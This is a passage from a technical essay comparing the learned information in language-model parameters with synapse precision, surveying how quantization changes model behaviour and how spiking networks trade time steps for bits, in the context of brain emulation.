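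where R is the number of bits per parameter, N the number of people and P the number of parameters. N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of the other facts, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on the names and on those facts. A model that can only guess a person's facts has e^p₂ = S₀, so the second term is zero. If it knows them all, p₂ is zero and the term is log2 S₀, or 47.6 bits per person.

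For a million people, knowing which names occur adds log2(160) ≈ 7.3 bits per person, which brings the total information in the biographies to about 55 million bits. A 27-million-parameter model that learned all of it would hold about 2 bits per parameter.

The models held roughly that much at most. When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models of every size from 1 million to 500 million parameters held at least 2 bits per parameter, and none held more than 2.3. With 100 appearances, the maximum was about 1 bit per parameter. The design of the network mattered little after long training. The models could also answer questions about the people, so they had not just memorized the wording.

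Allen-Zhu and Li then rounded the trained 16-bit models with GPTQ. The models still held 2 bits of learned information per parameter at 8-bit precision, but only 0.7 bits at 4-bit precision. A weight may therefore need more than 4 bits of storage to hold 2 bits of learned information, at least if it is rounded after training.

### Counting random strings

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token contains log2 2,048 = 11 bits, so a string contains 704 bits. Because the tokens are random, a model can predict a string only by memorizing it.

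Morris and colleagues measured memorization as compression. Encoding a token with a model's help takes −log2 p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. If p is 1/2, the token takes 1 bit instead of the 11 it would take without the model, so the model has memorized 10 bits of it. They added up these savings and gave each model more and more strings until the total stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters levelled off at 25.1 million bits, the content of about 36,000 strings.

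Across models with different depths and widths, those trained in BF16 learned an average of 3.51 bits per parameter, and those trained in FP32 learned 3.83. Doubling the storage bits increased the learned information by only 9%. Even that gain may not come from the extra storage, because BF16 can also erase small updates during training.

These are lower bounds, since another training method might fit more into the same weights. They also depend on the task. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used a similar method with random labels instead of random strings and found only 0.78 bits per parameter. *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026) estimated 0.5 to 1 bit. Both found that capacity grows in proportion to the number of parameters, so the estimates differ in how many bits each parameter adds.

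### Does capacity grow faster than the parameter count?

Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, dispute the proportionality itself. They trained small transformers on random facts of the form "Paris, capital of, France", showing each fact up to 40,000 times and searching thoroughly for good training settings. The width a transformer needed (the length of the list of numbers for each token) grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts. They suggest that language models may hold substantially more knowledge than earlier estimates imply.

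This result depends on leaving out the embedding table. For the dataset of 49,920 facts, which contained about 700,000 bits, the rest of the network had 4,617 parameters. That would be 152 bits for each of those parameters, far more than a 16- or 32-bit number can hold. Most of the information must be in the embedding table, which had a row for every subject and made up 99% of all parameters. When Basareh and colleagues include it, they get 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for their six largest datasets, close to Allen-Zhu and Li's result.

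Kajitsuka and Sato proved that roughly √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. This is also consistent with the measurements, because if each fact is worth one bit, √N parameters can hold N facts only if each parameter has at least √N bits. A million facts would take about a thousand parameters with a thousand bits each.

### Learned information in low-bit networks

Allen-Zhu and Li suspected that 4-bit models would keep more knowledge if trained with rounded weights. Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, tested this with biographies and models of up to about 50 million parameters. The table gives bits of learned information per parameter for 27-million-parameter models. The usual schedule lowers the learning rate gradually throughout training, and the short schedule lowers it only in the last 10%.

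| Weights | Rounded after training (GPTQ) | Trained with rounding, usual schedule | Trained with rounding, short schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit (no rounding) | – | 1.72 | 1.64 |
| 8-bit | 1.67 | 1.59 | 1.68 |
| 4-bit | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.23 |
| 3-bit | 0.00 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Ternary | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.41 |

Training with rounded weights helped a great deal, as Allen-Zhu and Li expected. After GPTQ, Paudel and Sheshappanavar's 4-bit models kept much less than Allen-Zhu and Li's (0.14 against 0.7 bits), and it isn't clear why, but both sets of models lost most of the measured knowledge. Similar losses seem to occur with real text. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that 4-bit rounding removed nearly three quarters of the verbatim memorization in a model with 410 million parameters.

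Some of the loss in the ternary models came from a fault in training. The models learned many facts, then lost most of their measured knowledge while the learning rate passed slowly through a certain range. Paudel and Sheshappanavar traced this to the birth month, which the models never learned to predict. The output weights for the twelve months kept growing, and the measured capacity collapsed. Removing the month from the biographies prevented the collapse. The models' other predictions hardly changed, so it is unclear how much knowledge they actually lost.

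With the short schedule, ternary models held about a quarter as much information as 16-bit models. Kumar and colleagues' formula for effective parameters, extrapolated to 1.58-bit weights, gives the same fraction.

### The limit for a single unit

Theory gives an upper limit on how much information each weight can hold in the simplest network, the perceptron. A perceptron is a single unit with n weights that outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is positive and −1 otherwise. Suppose it has to learn random labels, each +1 or −1, for random input patterns. Each label contains one bit of information.

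If the weights can take any value, a large perceptron can learn about 2n patterns, or 2 bits per weight, a result that Morris and colleagues credit to Cover (1965) and others. Cover counted how many ways of labelling p patterns some choice of weights can produce. The number is

2 × [C(p − 1, 0) + C(p − 1, 1) + … + C(p − 1, n − 1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For two weights and four patterns, this gives 2 × (1 + 3) = 8 of the 16 possible labellings. The share is exactly one half whenever p = 2n. In a large perceptron, it falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 around that point.

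A perceptron with n weights, each either +1 or −1, has only 2^n possible settings. Since p patterns can be labelled in 2^p ways, it can't reliably learn more than n patterns. Krauth and Mézard calculated in 1989 that the actual limit is about 0.83n.

Binary weights therefore cut a perceptron's capacity from 2 bits per weight to 0.83, but they use memory far more efficiently, holding 0.83 learned bits per bit of storage compared with 0.125 for 16-bit weights. The comparisons at equal memory show the same trade-off. These limits concern only whether suitable weights exist, and a learning rule may fail to find them.

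### Twenty-six sizes of synapse

For synapses, the best-known figure comes from *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity* (Bartol, Bromer and colleagues, 2015), which investigated how precisely experience sets the strength of a synapse. The ideal test would compare two synapses with exactly the same history. Such pairs sometimes occur naturally, when one axon (a neuron's output fibre) forms two synapses on the same dendrite, because both receive the same spikes and share the activity of the receiving cell.

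Bartol and colleagues reconstructed a tiny block of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories, from electron microscope images. They measured the volume of spine heads, the small bulbs on dendrites where these synapses sit. Including data from two other rats, they had 17 suitable pairs. The calculation went as follows:

1. For each pair, divide the standard deviation of the two volumes by their mean. The median was 0.083. For synapses from one axon onto different dendrites it was 0.39, and those were no more alike than random pairs.
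2. Find the range of sizes. The largest spine head had about 60 times the volume of the smallest.
3. Space the sizes so that 69% of the synapses belonging to one size fall closer to it than to its neighbours. Each size must then be 1 + 2 × 0.083 × 1.015 ≈ 1.17 times the one before.
4. Count how many such steps fit into the range: ln 60 / ln 1.17 ≈ 26.
5. Convert to bits: log2 26 ≈ 4.7.

The 69% threshold is a convention from research on perception. Only about 14 sizes, or 3.8 bits, would fit if they were far enough apart to classify 95% of synapses correctly. The sample is also small, with seventeen pairs from one part of the brain.

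Later work from the same group has given similar or lower figures. Samavat and colleagues (2024) replaced the detection threshold with Shannon's information theory, which also accounts for how often each size occurs. They found 24 sizes and 4.1 to 4.6 bits in the same hippocampal area. Bromer and colleagues (2018) applied the original method to another part of the hippocampus and found 2.7 bits, rising to 3.7 after strong stimulation.

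The pairs suggest roughly how many bits an emulation would need to store the strength of each synapse. Sixteen values (4 bits) spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a 60-fold range give a typical rounding error of about 8%, which is as large as the variation within a pair. Thirty-two values (5 bits) halve the error to about 4%. The variation within a pair is a fairer standard for a permanent rounding error than the noise in single spikes, because it is a difference in the synapses themselves.

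### Is size the same as strength?

All of this assumes that a synapse's size tracks its strength. Bartol and colleagues didn't measure the strength of any synapse in their pairs, though they had good reason to make this assumption, because spine volume correlates strongly with the area of the synapse, the number of receptors and the probability that a spike releases transmitter. Two spines of equal size could still differ in how their responses change during a burst of spikes, or in the hidden states that determine how easily their synapses change. The numbers of receptors also fluctuate. According to *Energetics of stochastic BCM type synaptic plasticity and storing of accurate information*, this spreads out the weights and can erase the information in them.

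The size of a synapse also doesn't capture which neurons it connects. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity* points out that if a new synapse can choose among n possible targets, its location can carry up to log2 n bits. For a thousand targets that is about 10 bits, more than twice what its size carries. Both figures are upper limits for an observer who can inspect every synapse. A brain has to retrieve the information through spikes and may recover much less.

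A single spike certainly doesn't transmit 4.7 bits about a synapse's strength. If a synapse releases transmitter with probability p, Bartol and colleagues calculate that averaging out the randomness to a relative error of 0.083 takes

(1 − p) / (p × 0.083²)

spikes. That is about 1,300 spikes for p = 0.1, or 22 minutes at one spike per second. They propose that synapses average over such periods when they adjust their size.

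Experiments also suggest that individual synapses change in all-or-none steps. Petersen and colleagues (1998) strengthened what appeared to be single synapses in slices of hippocampus and found that each jumped to a higher strength at its own threshold. O'Connor and colleagues (2005) found sudden jumps for both increases and decreases in strength. If a synapse has only two strengths, its strength can hold at most one bit.

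These experiments don't necessarily conflict with the finding of 26 sizes, because they followed synapses for minutes or hours, while a synapse's size may reflect weeks of growth. Dorkenwald and colleagues (2022) found that a two-state variable combined with continuous variation described synapse sizes well in the visual cortex of a mouse, which may reconcile the two results. An emulation that stored only the two states would lose the continuous variation, and nobody knows how much that matters.

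### How much does a brain actually learn?

A synapse that could hold 4.7 bits may hold much less learned information. If 10^14 synapses each held 4.7 bits of independent learned information, a thirty-year-old would have averaged about 500,000 bits of learning per second since birth. One argument is that the true total is at most about 100 billion bits (10^11), or a thousandth of a bit per synapse.

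Language models offer one way to estimate how much information the cortex stores. Perhaps a tenth of the human cortex mainly stores the kind of knowledge these models have, such as vocabulary, grammar and facts about the world. Judging by the models, that knowledge might compress to about 10^10 bits. If the rest of the cortex stores information at the same density, the whole cortex holds 10^11 bits, or roughly 10 gigabytes. As a check, that would mean permanently storing 100 bits per second for 25 years, which already seems like a lot.

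One reason a brain might need a thousand synapses per learned bit is that synapses compute as well as store information. A piece of knowledge used in a thousand computations may need a thousand synapses. The visual cortex, for example, must detect edges at every point in the visual field, but it can't reuse one set of weights everywhere, as an image classifier can. Other synapses may be innate, or may hold tentative guesses that never become firm knowledge.

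Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements give some support to the figure for language models. At 2 bits per parameter, 10^10 bits would fit into 5 billion parameters, and they estimate that 7 billion can store more facts than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain. Extrapolating from a tenth of the cortex to all of it is much less well supported, because both the fraction and the assumption that the whole cortex stores information at the same density are guesses. Memories of places, movements and personal events may take up more room than facts.

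People with exceptional memories are another problem for the estimate. Kim Peek reportedly memorized at least 9,000 books nearly word for word. Those books would take up about 3 gigabytes as well-compressed English text, but he also memorized material that compresses poorly, such as phone books. A limit of 100 gigabytes is safer, which raises the estimate to about a hundredth of a bit per synapse. A further objection is that a brain that stored its knowledge more compactly might need more computation to use it.

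Even if the low estimate is right, builders of a functional emulation couldn't store only 10 gigabytes, because a scan would give them the synapses and nobody knows how to extract the compressed knowledge from those. The estimate suggests that brains are highly redundant. That could make them tolerant of rounding, but only if the rounding errors average out across the synapses that share a piece of knowledge.

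### Comparing like with like

The table sets the figures side by side.

| | Storage bits | Distinguishable values | Learned information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter of a 16-bit language model | 16 | up to 65,536 | about 0.5 to 3.6 bits |
| The same parameter rounded to 8 bits | 8 | up to 256 | about 2 bits (biographies) |
| Synapse in rat hippocampus | the emulation's designers choose | about 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits | not measured |
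| Average human synapse | the emulation's designers choose | unknown | perhaps 0.001 to 0.01 bits |

The apparent match between networks and brains comes from comparing the learned information per parameter with the number of possible sizes per synapse. A synapse could take any of 26 sizes without storing anything learned, just as a weight can be set at random. If the low estimate for the brain is even roughly right, a parameter holds hundreds or thousands of times more learned information than a synapse.

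The 26 synapse sizes are most comparable to the number of values a network's weights need. For the biographies, 256 values were enough after training and 16 were too few, so the weights needed between 4 and 8 bits. The 26 sizes correspond to 4.7 bits, which is also in that range, but this figure describes how precisely a rat's hippocampus sets the size of its synapses. The pairs of synapses don't show how precise those sizes have to be for the hippocampus to work.

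## What losses do standard tests of quantized models miss?

Standard tests mostly report an average score on short questions in English. A quantized model can keep that average while many of its individual answers change. It can also get worse at tasks the tests leave out, such as finding facts in long documents or working in other languages. Most of these losses in ability appear at 4 bits and below.

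Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly. After rounding, 5 of its right answers become wrong and 5 wrong answers become right. The score is still 60%, but a tenth of the answers have changed. In principle, the difference could be much larger. Rababah, Qamar and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Illusion of Equivalency* that when two models both score 60%, the questions they both answer correctly may make up as few as 20% of the test.

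### Flipped answers

In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured flips, which are answers that change from right to wrong or from wrong to right after quantization. They tested six quantization schemes on seven tests. Average accuracy fell by 2% at most, but up to 13.6% of answers flipped. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations caused almost no flips. Also counting changes from one wrong answer to another would raise the count by a further 43% on MMLU.

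The table shows what percentage of each original model's right and wrong answers on MMLU changed. The 8-bit method is LLM.int8(), which keeps outlier channels in 16 bits, and the 4-bit method is GPTQ.

| Model | Right answers changed, 8-bit | Wrong answers changed, 8-bit | Right answers changed, 4-bit | Wrong answers changed, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 4.7 | 7.9 | 9.3 | 15.3 |
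| Llama 2, 13 billion | 3.2 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 14.4 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 3.0 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 9.5 |
| Yi, 34 billion | 1.6 | 7.8 | 5.8 | 18.4 |

Gains and losses nearly cancel because models are less confident in their wrong answers, and a small disturbance is more likely to swap two options that are nearly tied. In the largest Llama 2, the gap in probability between the top two options averaged 0.76 when the answer was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. Without this difference, a random change should spoil a right answer more easily than it repairs a wrong one.

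If that model originally had 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones, about 2.2 of the right answers become wrong at 4 bits. About 3.8 of the wrong answers also change, and if half of those switch to the correct option, 1.9 become right. The score then falls by only about 0.3 points, although about six of the 100 answers are different.

Dutta and colleagues also had GPT-4 grade the models' replies in short conversations. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 scored 7.43 out of 10 at 16 bits and 6.80 to 7.02 at 4 bits. But the 8-bit GPTQ version, which had almost no flips, also fell to 7.23, and some smaller models scored higher after rounding. This is weak evidence that flips make a model's writing worse, because the test used only 80 conversations and a noisy grader.

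### Measuring the distance from the original

Flips register only when an answer crosses the line between right and wrong. A finer comparison uses the probabilities that the two models give to each possible next token. If p(v) is the original's probability for token v and q(v) is the quantized model's, two common measures are

total variation = ½ Σ |p(v) − q(v)|

KL divergence = Σ p(v) × ln(p(v) / q(v)).

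Suppose the original model gives "yes" a probability of 60% and "no" 40%, while the quantized model gives them 45% and 55%. The preferred answer has changed, the total variation is 0.15 and the KL divergence is 0.045. If "yes" had fallen half as far, to 52.5%, the total variation would be half as large, but the KL divergence would be a quarter as large.

Dutta and colleagues argued that developers should report KL divergence and flips as well as accuracy, because a quantized model is meant to replace the original, not just match its capability. Later work favours total variation over KL divergence. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 models with their originals, running each pair on the same text. The share of positions where the most probable token changed was typically 1.05 times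 the total variation. Predicting this share from KL divergence required taking its square root and multiplying by a factor that varied fourfold across models and texts.

With plain rounding to 4 bits, the median KL divergence was 0.108. By Felicio's factors, that corresponds to changes in roughly 4 to 19% of next-token choices. At 2 bits, 94 to 100% of the choices changed.

Two formats with the same bit-width and accuracy can differ a lot in distance. Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy is Not Enough*, tested two 4-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on questions about everyday physics. They scored 77.1% and 77.2%, compared with 77.3% for the original, but their total variation from it was 0.052 and 0.215. The closer version keeps sensitive parts at higher precision. (These distances are for the first token after the question, so 0.215 doesn't mean that 21.5% of the answers changed.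 Only 4.1% flipped.)

The same researchers found a case that counting flips also misses. On a true-or-false test, two small models answered "true" to every question at every precision from 16 bits down to 2, so their accuracy stayed at 62.2% and no answers flipped.

A larger KL divergence from the original model doesn't necessarily mean lower quality. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on programming, mathematics, following instructions and using tools. KL divergence predicted the average score well when the comparison included badly damaged versions, but the paper found no reliable relationship among the versions closest to the original. There, KL divergence still tracked how many outcomes changed, but not whether the changes were gains or losses. Eighteen of the 28 Qwen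 versions and 22 of the 41 Devstral versions kept at least 99% of the original model's average score.

Small distances are also hard to compute. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that the standard function in PyTorch, a widely used programming library, gave negative averages for 24 of a model's 28 layers when run in 16 bits. A true KL divergence can't be negative. The errors were worst for the copies closest to the original.

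### Long documents and other languages

Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on long inputs and long answers (*Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?*, 2025). The two 8-bit methods lowered the average score by less than 1 point. The 4-bit methods lowered it by 1.8 points (AWQ), 2.7 points (GPTQ) and 6.9 points (NF4, which many software libraries use by default).

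The largest losses came on tests of finding facts hidden in long texts. At 128,000 tokens, the average loss with 4-bit weights was as high as 23%. Large models were not reliably protected. In a search test covering 26 languages, Llama-3.1-70B lost 59 points with NF4, while the similarly large Qwen2.5-72B gained 0.6. Long inputs don't always cause large losses at 4 bits, since Nemotron 3 Ultra lost very little on retrieval from a million tokens.

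In the same 26-language test, 4-bit rounding lowered scores by 2.1 to 4.6 points in English and by up to 14 points in other languages. The languages with the least training data didn't always have the largest losses. With NF4, the average loss was 8.4 points in Hindi, Sesotho, Swahili and Tamil, but 14 points in the non-English languages with plenty of training data. One of the five models lost 59 points, which would lower the average by about 12, so it probably accounts for most of the 14-point loss. At 8 bits, no group of languages lost more than 1.3 points.

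### Rare facts

Mekala and colleagues had the original and quantized models write biographies of 100 people and checked the claims. The 4-bit methods lowered the factuality score by 1.3 to 2.1 points. The loss was largest, at up to 3.7 points, for the people Wikipedia mentions most often, because the original models already contained little information about obscure people that rounding could erase.

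Much of the decline came from models that stopped making claims. The share of Llama-3.1-70B's biographies that contained no checkable claims rose from 29% at 16 bits to 52% with NF4. Such a change would matter a great deal in a copy of a person, even if everything the copy said was true.

This loss is much milder than in the experiments with invented biographies, where 4-bit rounding after training destroyed most of the measured knowledge. Those models were small and held nearly as many facts as they could store, so the results don't necessarily conflict. In the newer study, the effect on facts varied by model, but larger models seemed to lose less coherence in their stories. Averaged over all the methods, coherence fell by 6.8 points in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and by 2 points in the 32-billion one, and rose by 0.7 points in the largest.

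### Longer reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and coarse rounding can make these traces longer. According to *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026), a model with 1.5 billion parameters wrote 32% more on one test after GPTQ reduced its weights to 3 bits. Traces also grew when weights, activations and the attention cache all had 4 bits. Accuracy scores don't measure this extra text, which offsets part of the saving from smaller weights.

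Larger models lost less accuracy, and a 14-billion-parameter model with 3-bit weights lost only 4% in average accuracy. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* likewise found that outputs grew longer only with aggressive rounding, mainly in small models, and did not grow longer where accuracy had barely dropped.

At 2 bits, models can get stuck repeating themselves. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports correlations of −0.85 and −0.88 between changes in accuracy and changes in the rate of such loops. There is some evidence that longer reasoning traces are partly a cause of errors and not just a symptom of confusion, because discouraging the phrases that mark overthinking reduced the errors associated with it.

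### Confidence and tool use

A model is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives an 80% probability are right about 80% of the time. Accuracy scores ignore these probabilities. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites work by Proskurina and colleagues, who found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered models' confidence in the true answer, especially on questions where the original model was already unsure. The effect varied with model family and size. Lower confidence doesn't necessarily mean worse calibration, and could improve it if the original model was overconfident on those questions.

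The best evidence on tool use comes from Nikolić and colleagues, whose tests included calling software functions correctly. Among the 17 versions of Qwen3.6 closest to the original, more test outcomes changed as KL divergence grew (a correlation of 0.91), but the score showed no reliable decline. Devstral's score fell steadily among its more damaged versions, which included those with 2 to 3 bits. Two models of different designs are too few to establish whether larger models tolerate quantization better.

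### Forgotten knowledge that comes back

Developers sometimes train a finished model to forget particular material, such as private data or dangerous instructions. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) showed that rounding such a model's weights can restore what it had apparently forgotten. In tests on news articles, *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) found that models had about 13% of the original model's knowledge of the material after unlearning, but about 54% once their weights were rounded to 4 bits.

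*QUAIL* (2026) attributes this to unlearning changing the weights so little that rounding erases the changes, just as it erases small updates during training. With standard unlearning methods, more than 99.9% of weights rounded to the same 4-bit value as before unlearning.

Despite that figure, the edit's average change may survive with a lot of added noise, much as it does with stochastic rounding, because the few weights that do cross a boundary move by a full step. The study of news articles offers a complementary explanation, that the forgetting holds only within a narrow range of weight settings and even a small disturbance pushes the model out of it.

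The size of the effect depends on the method and the test. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) also found that knowledge returned with every gradient-based method it tested, but its recovery gaps were only 0.06 to 0.07.

These results show that weight differences too small for a 4-bit format can determine specific behaviour. If a person overcame a fear through slight changes at many synapses, a coarsely rounded emulation might have the fear again yet do just as well on an exam. But unlearning makes unusually small changes to weights, and learning in a brain may make larger ones. If synapses change in large, all-or-none steps, as some experiments suggest, the changes would be much more likely to survive rounding.

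### Accuracy or agreement?

For task matching, changed answers don't matter as long as the overall quality is the same. But a functional emulation has to answer as the original person would, including when the person would be wrong. In the example with 100 questions, the rounded model gets the same score as the original, but ten of its answers are different. All ten would count as errors in an emulation, including the five that changed from wrong to right.

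Perfect agreement would be too strict a standard, because even two 16-bit versions of the same model don't meet it. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran models in BF16 and FP16, always choosing the most probable token. The two formats gave different outputs for 49 to 100% of prompts. On school mathematics, 19% of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers were right in one format and wrong in the other.

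These differences usually begin with a near tie between two tokens, and one changed token then alters everything that follows. Even if each token had only an independent 1% chance of changing, a 100-token reply would stay identical just 37% of the time (0.99^100). Many of the differences are harmless. On a programming test, the two versions of the Qwen model wrote identical text for only 26% of the problems, but in 98% of cases their programs either both passed or both failed.

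Some of the flips attributed to coarse rounding may therefore come from this general sensitivity. Dutta and colleagues found that 12 to 30% of answers to school mathematics problems flipped with 8- and 4-bit methods, but they used different models, so we can't simply subtract the 19% from their figures.

Sandberg and Bostrom propose keeping an emulation's errors below the brain's own noise. This suggests a fairer standard for answers, which is that the emulation should disagree with the original no more often than the original disagrees with itself on two different days. But a fixed rounding error doesn't average out as noise does, so it could make the emulation slightly more cautious than the original every day.

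Such a bias can be hard to detect from a single answer but become obvious over many. Suppose the original would say yes to a certain kind of request 50% of the time and the emulation 55%. Someone who sees one answer can guess which of the two gave it with at most 52.5% accuracy. After 1,000 independent answers, the best guess is right about 94% of the time. A spouse or close friend, who sees many answers over the years, might therefore notice a difference that exams would miss.

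If rounding affects brains as it affects language models, a functional emulation with 8-bit weights would behave more like the original than one with 4-bit weights, which is a reason to prefer 8-bit weights even where both get the same test score. Simulations of neural circuits can test this assumption more directly than language models can.

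## How many time steps does a spiking network need to match a conventional one?

A spiking network that sends on-off spikes usually needs dozens to hundreds of time steps to match a conventional network. Some recent spiking networks need only one or two, but mostly because each spike can take several values, which brings back many of the bits that spikes were supposed to replace.

In each time step, a unit in a spiking network either spikes or does not, so its output is one bit. Activations in a conventional network usually have 8 or 16 bits. Engineers build spiking networks mainly to save energy on specialized chips, and often make them by converting a trained conventional network. Conversion usually keeps the weights, so it tests fairly directly how well one-bit outputs can replace more precise ones.

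### From activations to firing rates

The usual method replaces every unit with an integrate-and-fire unit, a very simple model neuron. Rueckauer, Lungu and colleagues (2017), in *Conversion of Continuous-Valued Deep Networks to Efficient Event-Driven Networks for Image Classification*, worked out the theory behind it. The procedure is:

1. Copy the weights of the trained network.
2. Run sample inputs through the original network and record the largest activation in each layer. Make this the layer's firing threshold.
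3. Show the spiking network an input for T time steps. In each step, every unit adds up the weighted spikes it receives and adds the result to its membrane potential.
4. If the potential reaches the threshold, the unit sends a spike and subtracts the threshold from its potential.
5. After T steps, choose the answer whose output unit has spiked most often.

Suppose the threshold is 1 and a unit receives 0.4 in every step. Its potential rises from 0.4 to 0.8 to 1.2, and the unit spikes, which subtracts the threshold and leaves 0.2. The potential then rises to 0.6 and 1.0, and the unit spikes again. Two spikes in five steps make a rate of 0.4, which equals the activation of the original unit. Some earlier methods reset the potential to zero after a spike, which discards the surplus of 0.2. The unit then spikes every third step, and its rate stays at 0.33 however long the simulation runs.

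Adding up all the changes in a unit's potential v over T steps gives

average output = weighted sum of average inputs − (v(T) − v(0)) / T.

The first term is what the original unit computes. The second is the error, which shrinks as T grows, provided the potential stays within bounds. If the weighted sum is negative, the unit eventually stops firing, which matches an activation function that outputs zero for negative sums.

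### Time instead of bits

A unit can send 0 to T spikes in T steps, so its spike count can take T + 1 values. Matching the 2^b values of a b-bit activation therefore takes 2^b − 1 steps, or 255 steps for 8 bits.

This assumes regular firing. If a unit instead fires at random with probability p in each step, its measured rate over T steps has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/T). For p = 1/2, this is 0.5/√T, and reducing it to 1/256 takes 128² (about 16,400) steps.

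| Bits | Steps with regular firing | Steps with random firing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 15 | 64 |
| 8 | 255 | 16,384 |
| 16 | 65,535 | about 1.1 billion |

Each extra bit doubles the number of steps needed with regular firing and quadruples it with random firing. This comparison still understates how many steps random firing needs, because rounding to 8 bits leaves a typical error of only 0.29 of a rounding step, and matching that would take about 197,000 steps of random firing.

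Accuracy often levels off well before 2^b − 1 steps. In *Analysis of the relation between bitdepth and timesteps*, Steennis (2025) ran converted image classifiers for 500 steps, found that they all reached their best accuracy in fewer than 255, and called the formula a huge overestimate. However, Steennis mainly compares each network with its own best result, which shows when extra steps stop helping, and most of the networks levelled off below the accuracy of the originals.

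### Three sources of error

*Optimal ANN-SNN Conversion for High-accuracy and Ultra-low-latency Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Fang and colleagues, 2023) attributes the loss of accuracy in conversion to clipping, coarse spike counts and the uneven arrival of spikes.

Clipping occurs because a unit can't fire more than once per step, so it can't represent activations above its threshold. A very high threshold avoids this but makes most units fire too rarely. In the first layer of one image classifier, Rueckauer and colleagues found a largest activation of 23.16, while 99.9% of activations were below 6.83. Using the lower figure as the threshold clips one activation in a thousand and makes all the others more than three times as precise. (Outliers cause the same problem in ordinary quantization.)

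The threshold also has to allow for the input a unit receives in a single time step, which can exceed its total in the original network. If a unit's inputs are 1 and 0.5, both with a weight of 1, the original total is 1.5. In the spiking network, the first input spikes in every step and the second in half of them, so the unit receives 2 in half of the steps. Sengupta, Ye and colleagues (2019), in *Going Deeper in Spiking Neural Networks*, therefore set each layer's threshold from the input measured while running the spiking network. This reduced the accuracy lost in converting VGG-16, a large image classifier, from 1.13 to 0.56 percentage points on ImageNet.

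Coarse spike counts cause an ordinary rounding error. Bu and colleagues reduce it by training the original network with activations limited to a few levels, typically 4 or 8 above zero, so that a short count can represent them. They also start each unit's potential at half the threshold, so that the unit rounds to the nearest count instead of always down. The network also learns the upper limit of its activations. Using that limit as the threshold can eliminate clipping, according to *Converting High-Performance and Low-Latency SNNs through Explicit Modelling of Residual Error* (2024).

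Uneven arrival is harder to fix. In an example from Bu and colleagues, a unit with a threshold of 1 has two inputs, with weights of 2 and −2. The first spikes three times in five steps and the second twice, so the output should be 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. The actual output depends on the order of the spikes:

| First input spikes in steps | Second input spikes in steps | Output spikes | Output rate |
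|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5 | 2, 4 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2 | 1 | 0.2 |

When a unit's positive inputs arrive before its negative ones, it fires too often, because it can't cancel spikes it has already sent. One remedy is to delay each layer until its inputs settle. In the classifier Inception-V3, Rueckauer and colleagues held each layer's potentials at zero for ten steps longer than the previous layer's. Another remedy is calibration, which adjusts the weights and constants to offset conversion errors. In a comparison by Bu and colleagues, a calibrated VGG-16 reached 63.6% accuracy on ImageNet after 32 steps, while a method that shifts the thresholds reached 0.1%, no better than guessing.

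Rueckauer and colleagues measured how much several of these remedies help on CIFAR-10. A naive conversion had an error of 83.5%. Balancing the thresholds lowered it to 40.2%, and subtractive reset cut about another 20 points. Feeding in the image as constant values instead of random spikes lowered the error to 16.4%, and the 99.9% rule lowered it to 12.18%, compared with 12.14% for the original network.

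### Accuracy against time steps

Sengupta and colleagues were the first to report competitive results for a spiking network on the full ImageNet test, using 2,500 steps. Later methods need far fewer, but the number of steps has fallen faster than the number of bits each unit sends. All the networks in this table are versions of VGG-16:

| Method | Steps | Bits sent per value | Original accuracy (%) | Spiking accuracy (%) |
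|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sengupta and colleagues | 2,500 | 2,500 | 70.5 | 70.0 |
| Bu and colleagues | 256 | 256 | 74.3 | 74.2 |
| Bu and colleagues | 64 | 64 | 74.3 | 72.9 |
| Bu and colleagues | 16 | 16 | 74.3 | 51.0 |
| Differential coding (2025) | 8 | 24 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Binary-weighted spikes (2026) | 2 | 13 | 71.1 | 71.1 |

The last two rows come from *A New Perspective on ANN-to-SNN Conversion* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes the method in the last row. This method gives successive spikes different values. For an activation of 1.4, the first spike is worth 1 and leaves 0.4. The unit doubles the remainder to 0.8, which is too small for a spike, and doubles it again to 1.6, which triggers a spike worth 1/4. The total so far is 1.25, or 1.01 in binary. With up to n such spikes, a unit can distinguish 2^n values, compared with n + 1 for spikes of equal value.

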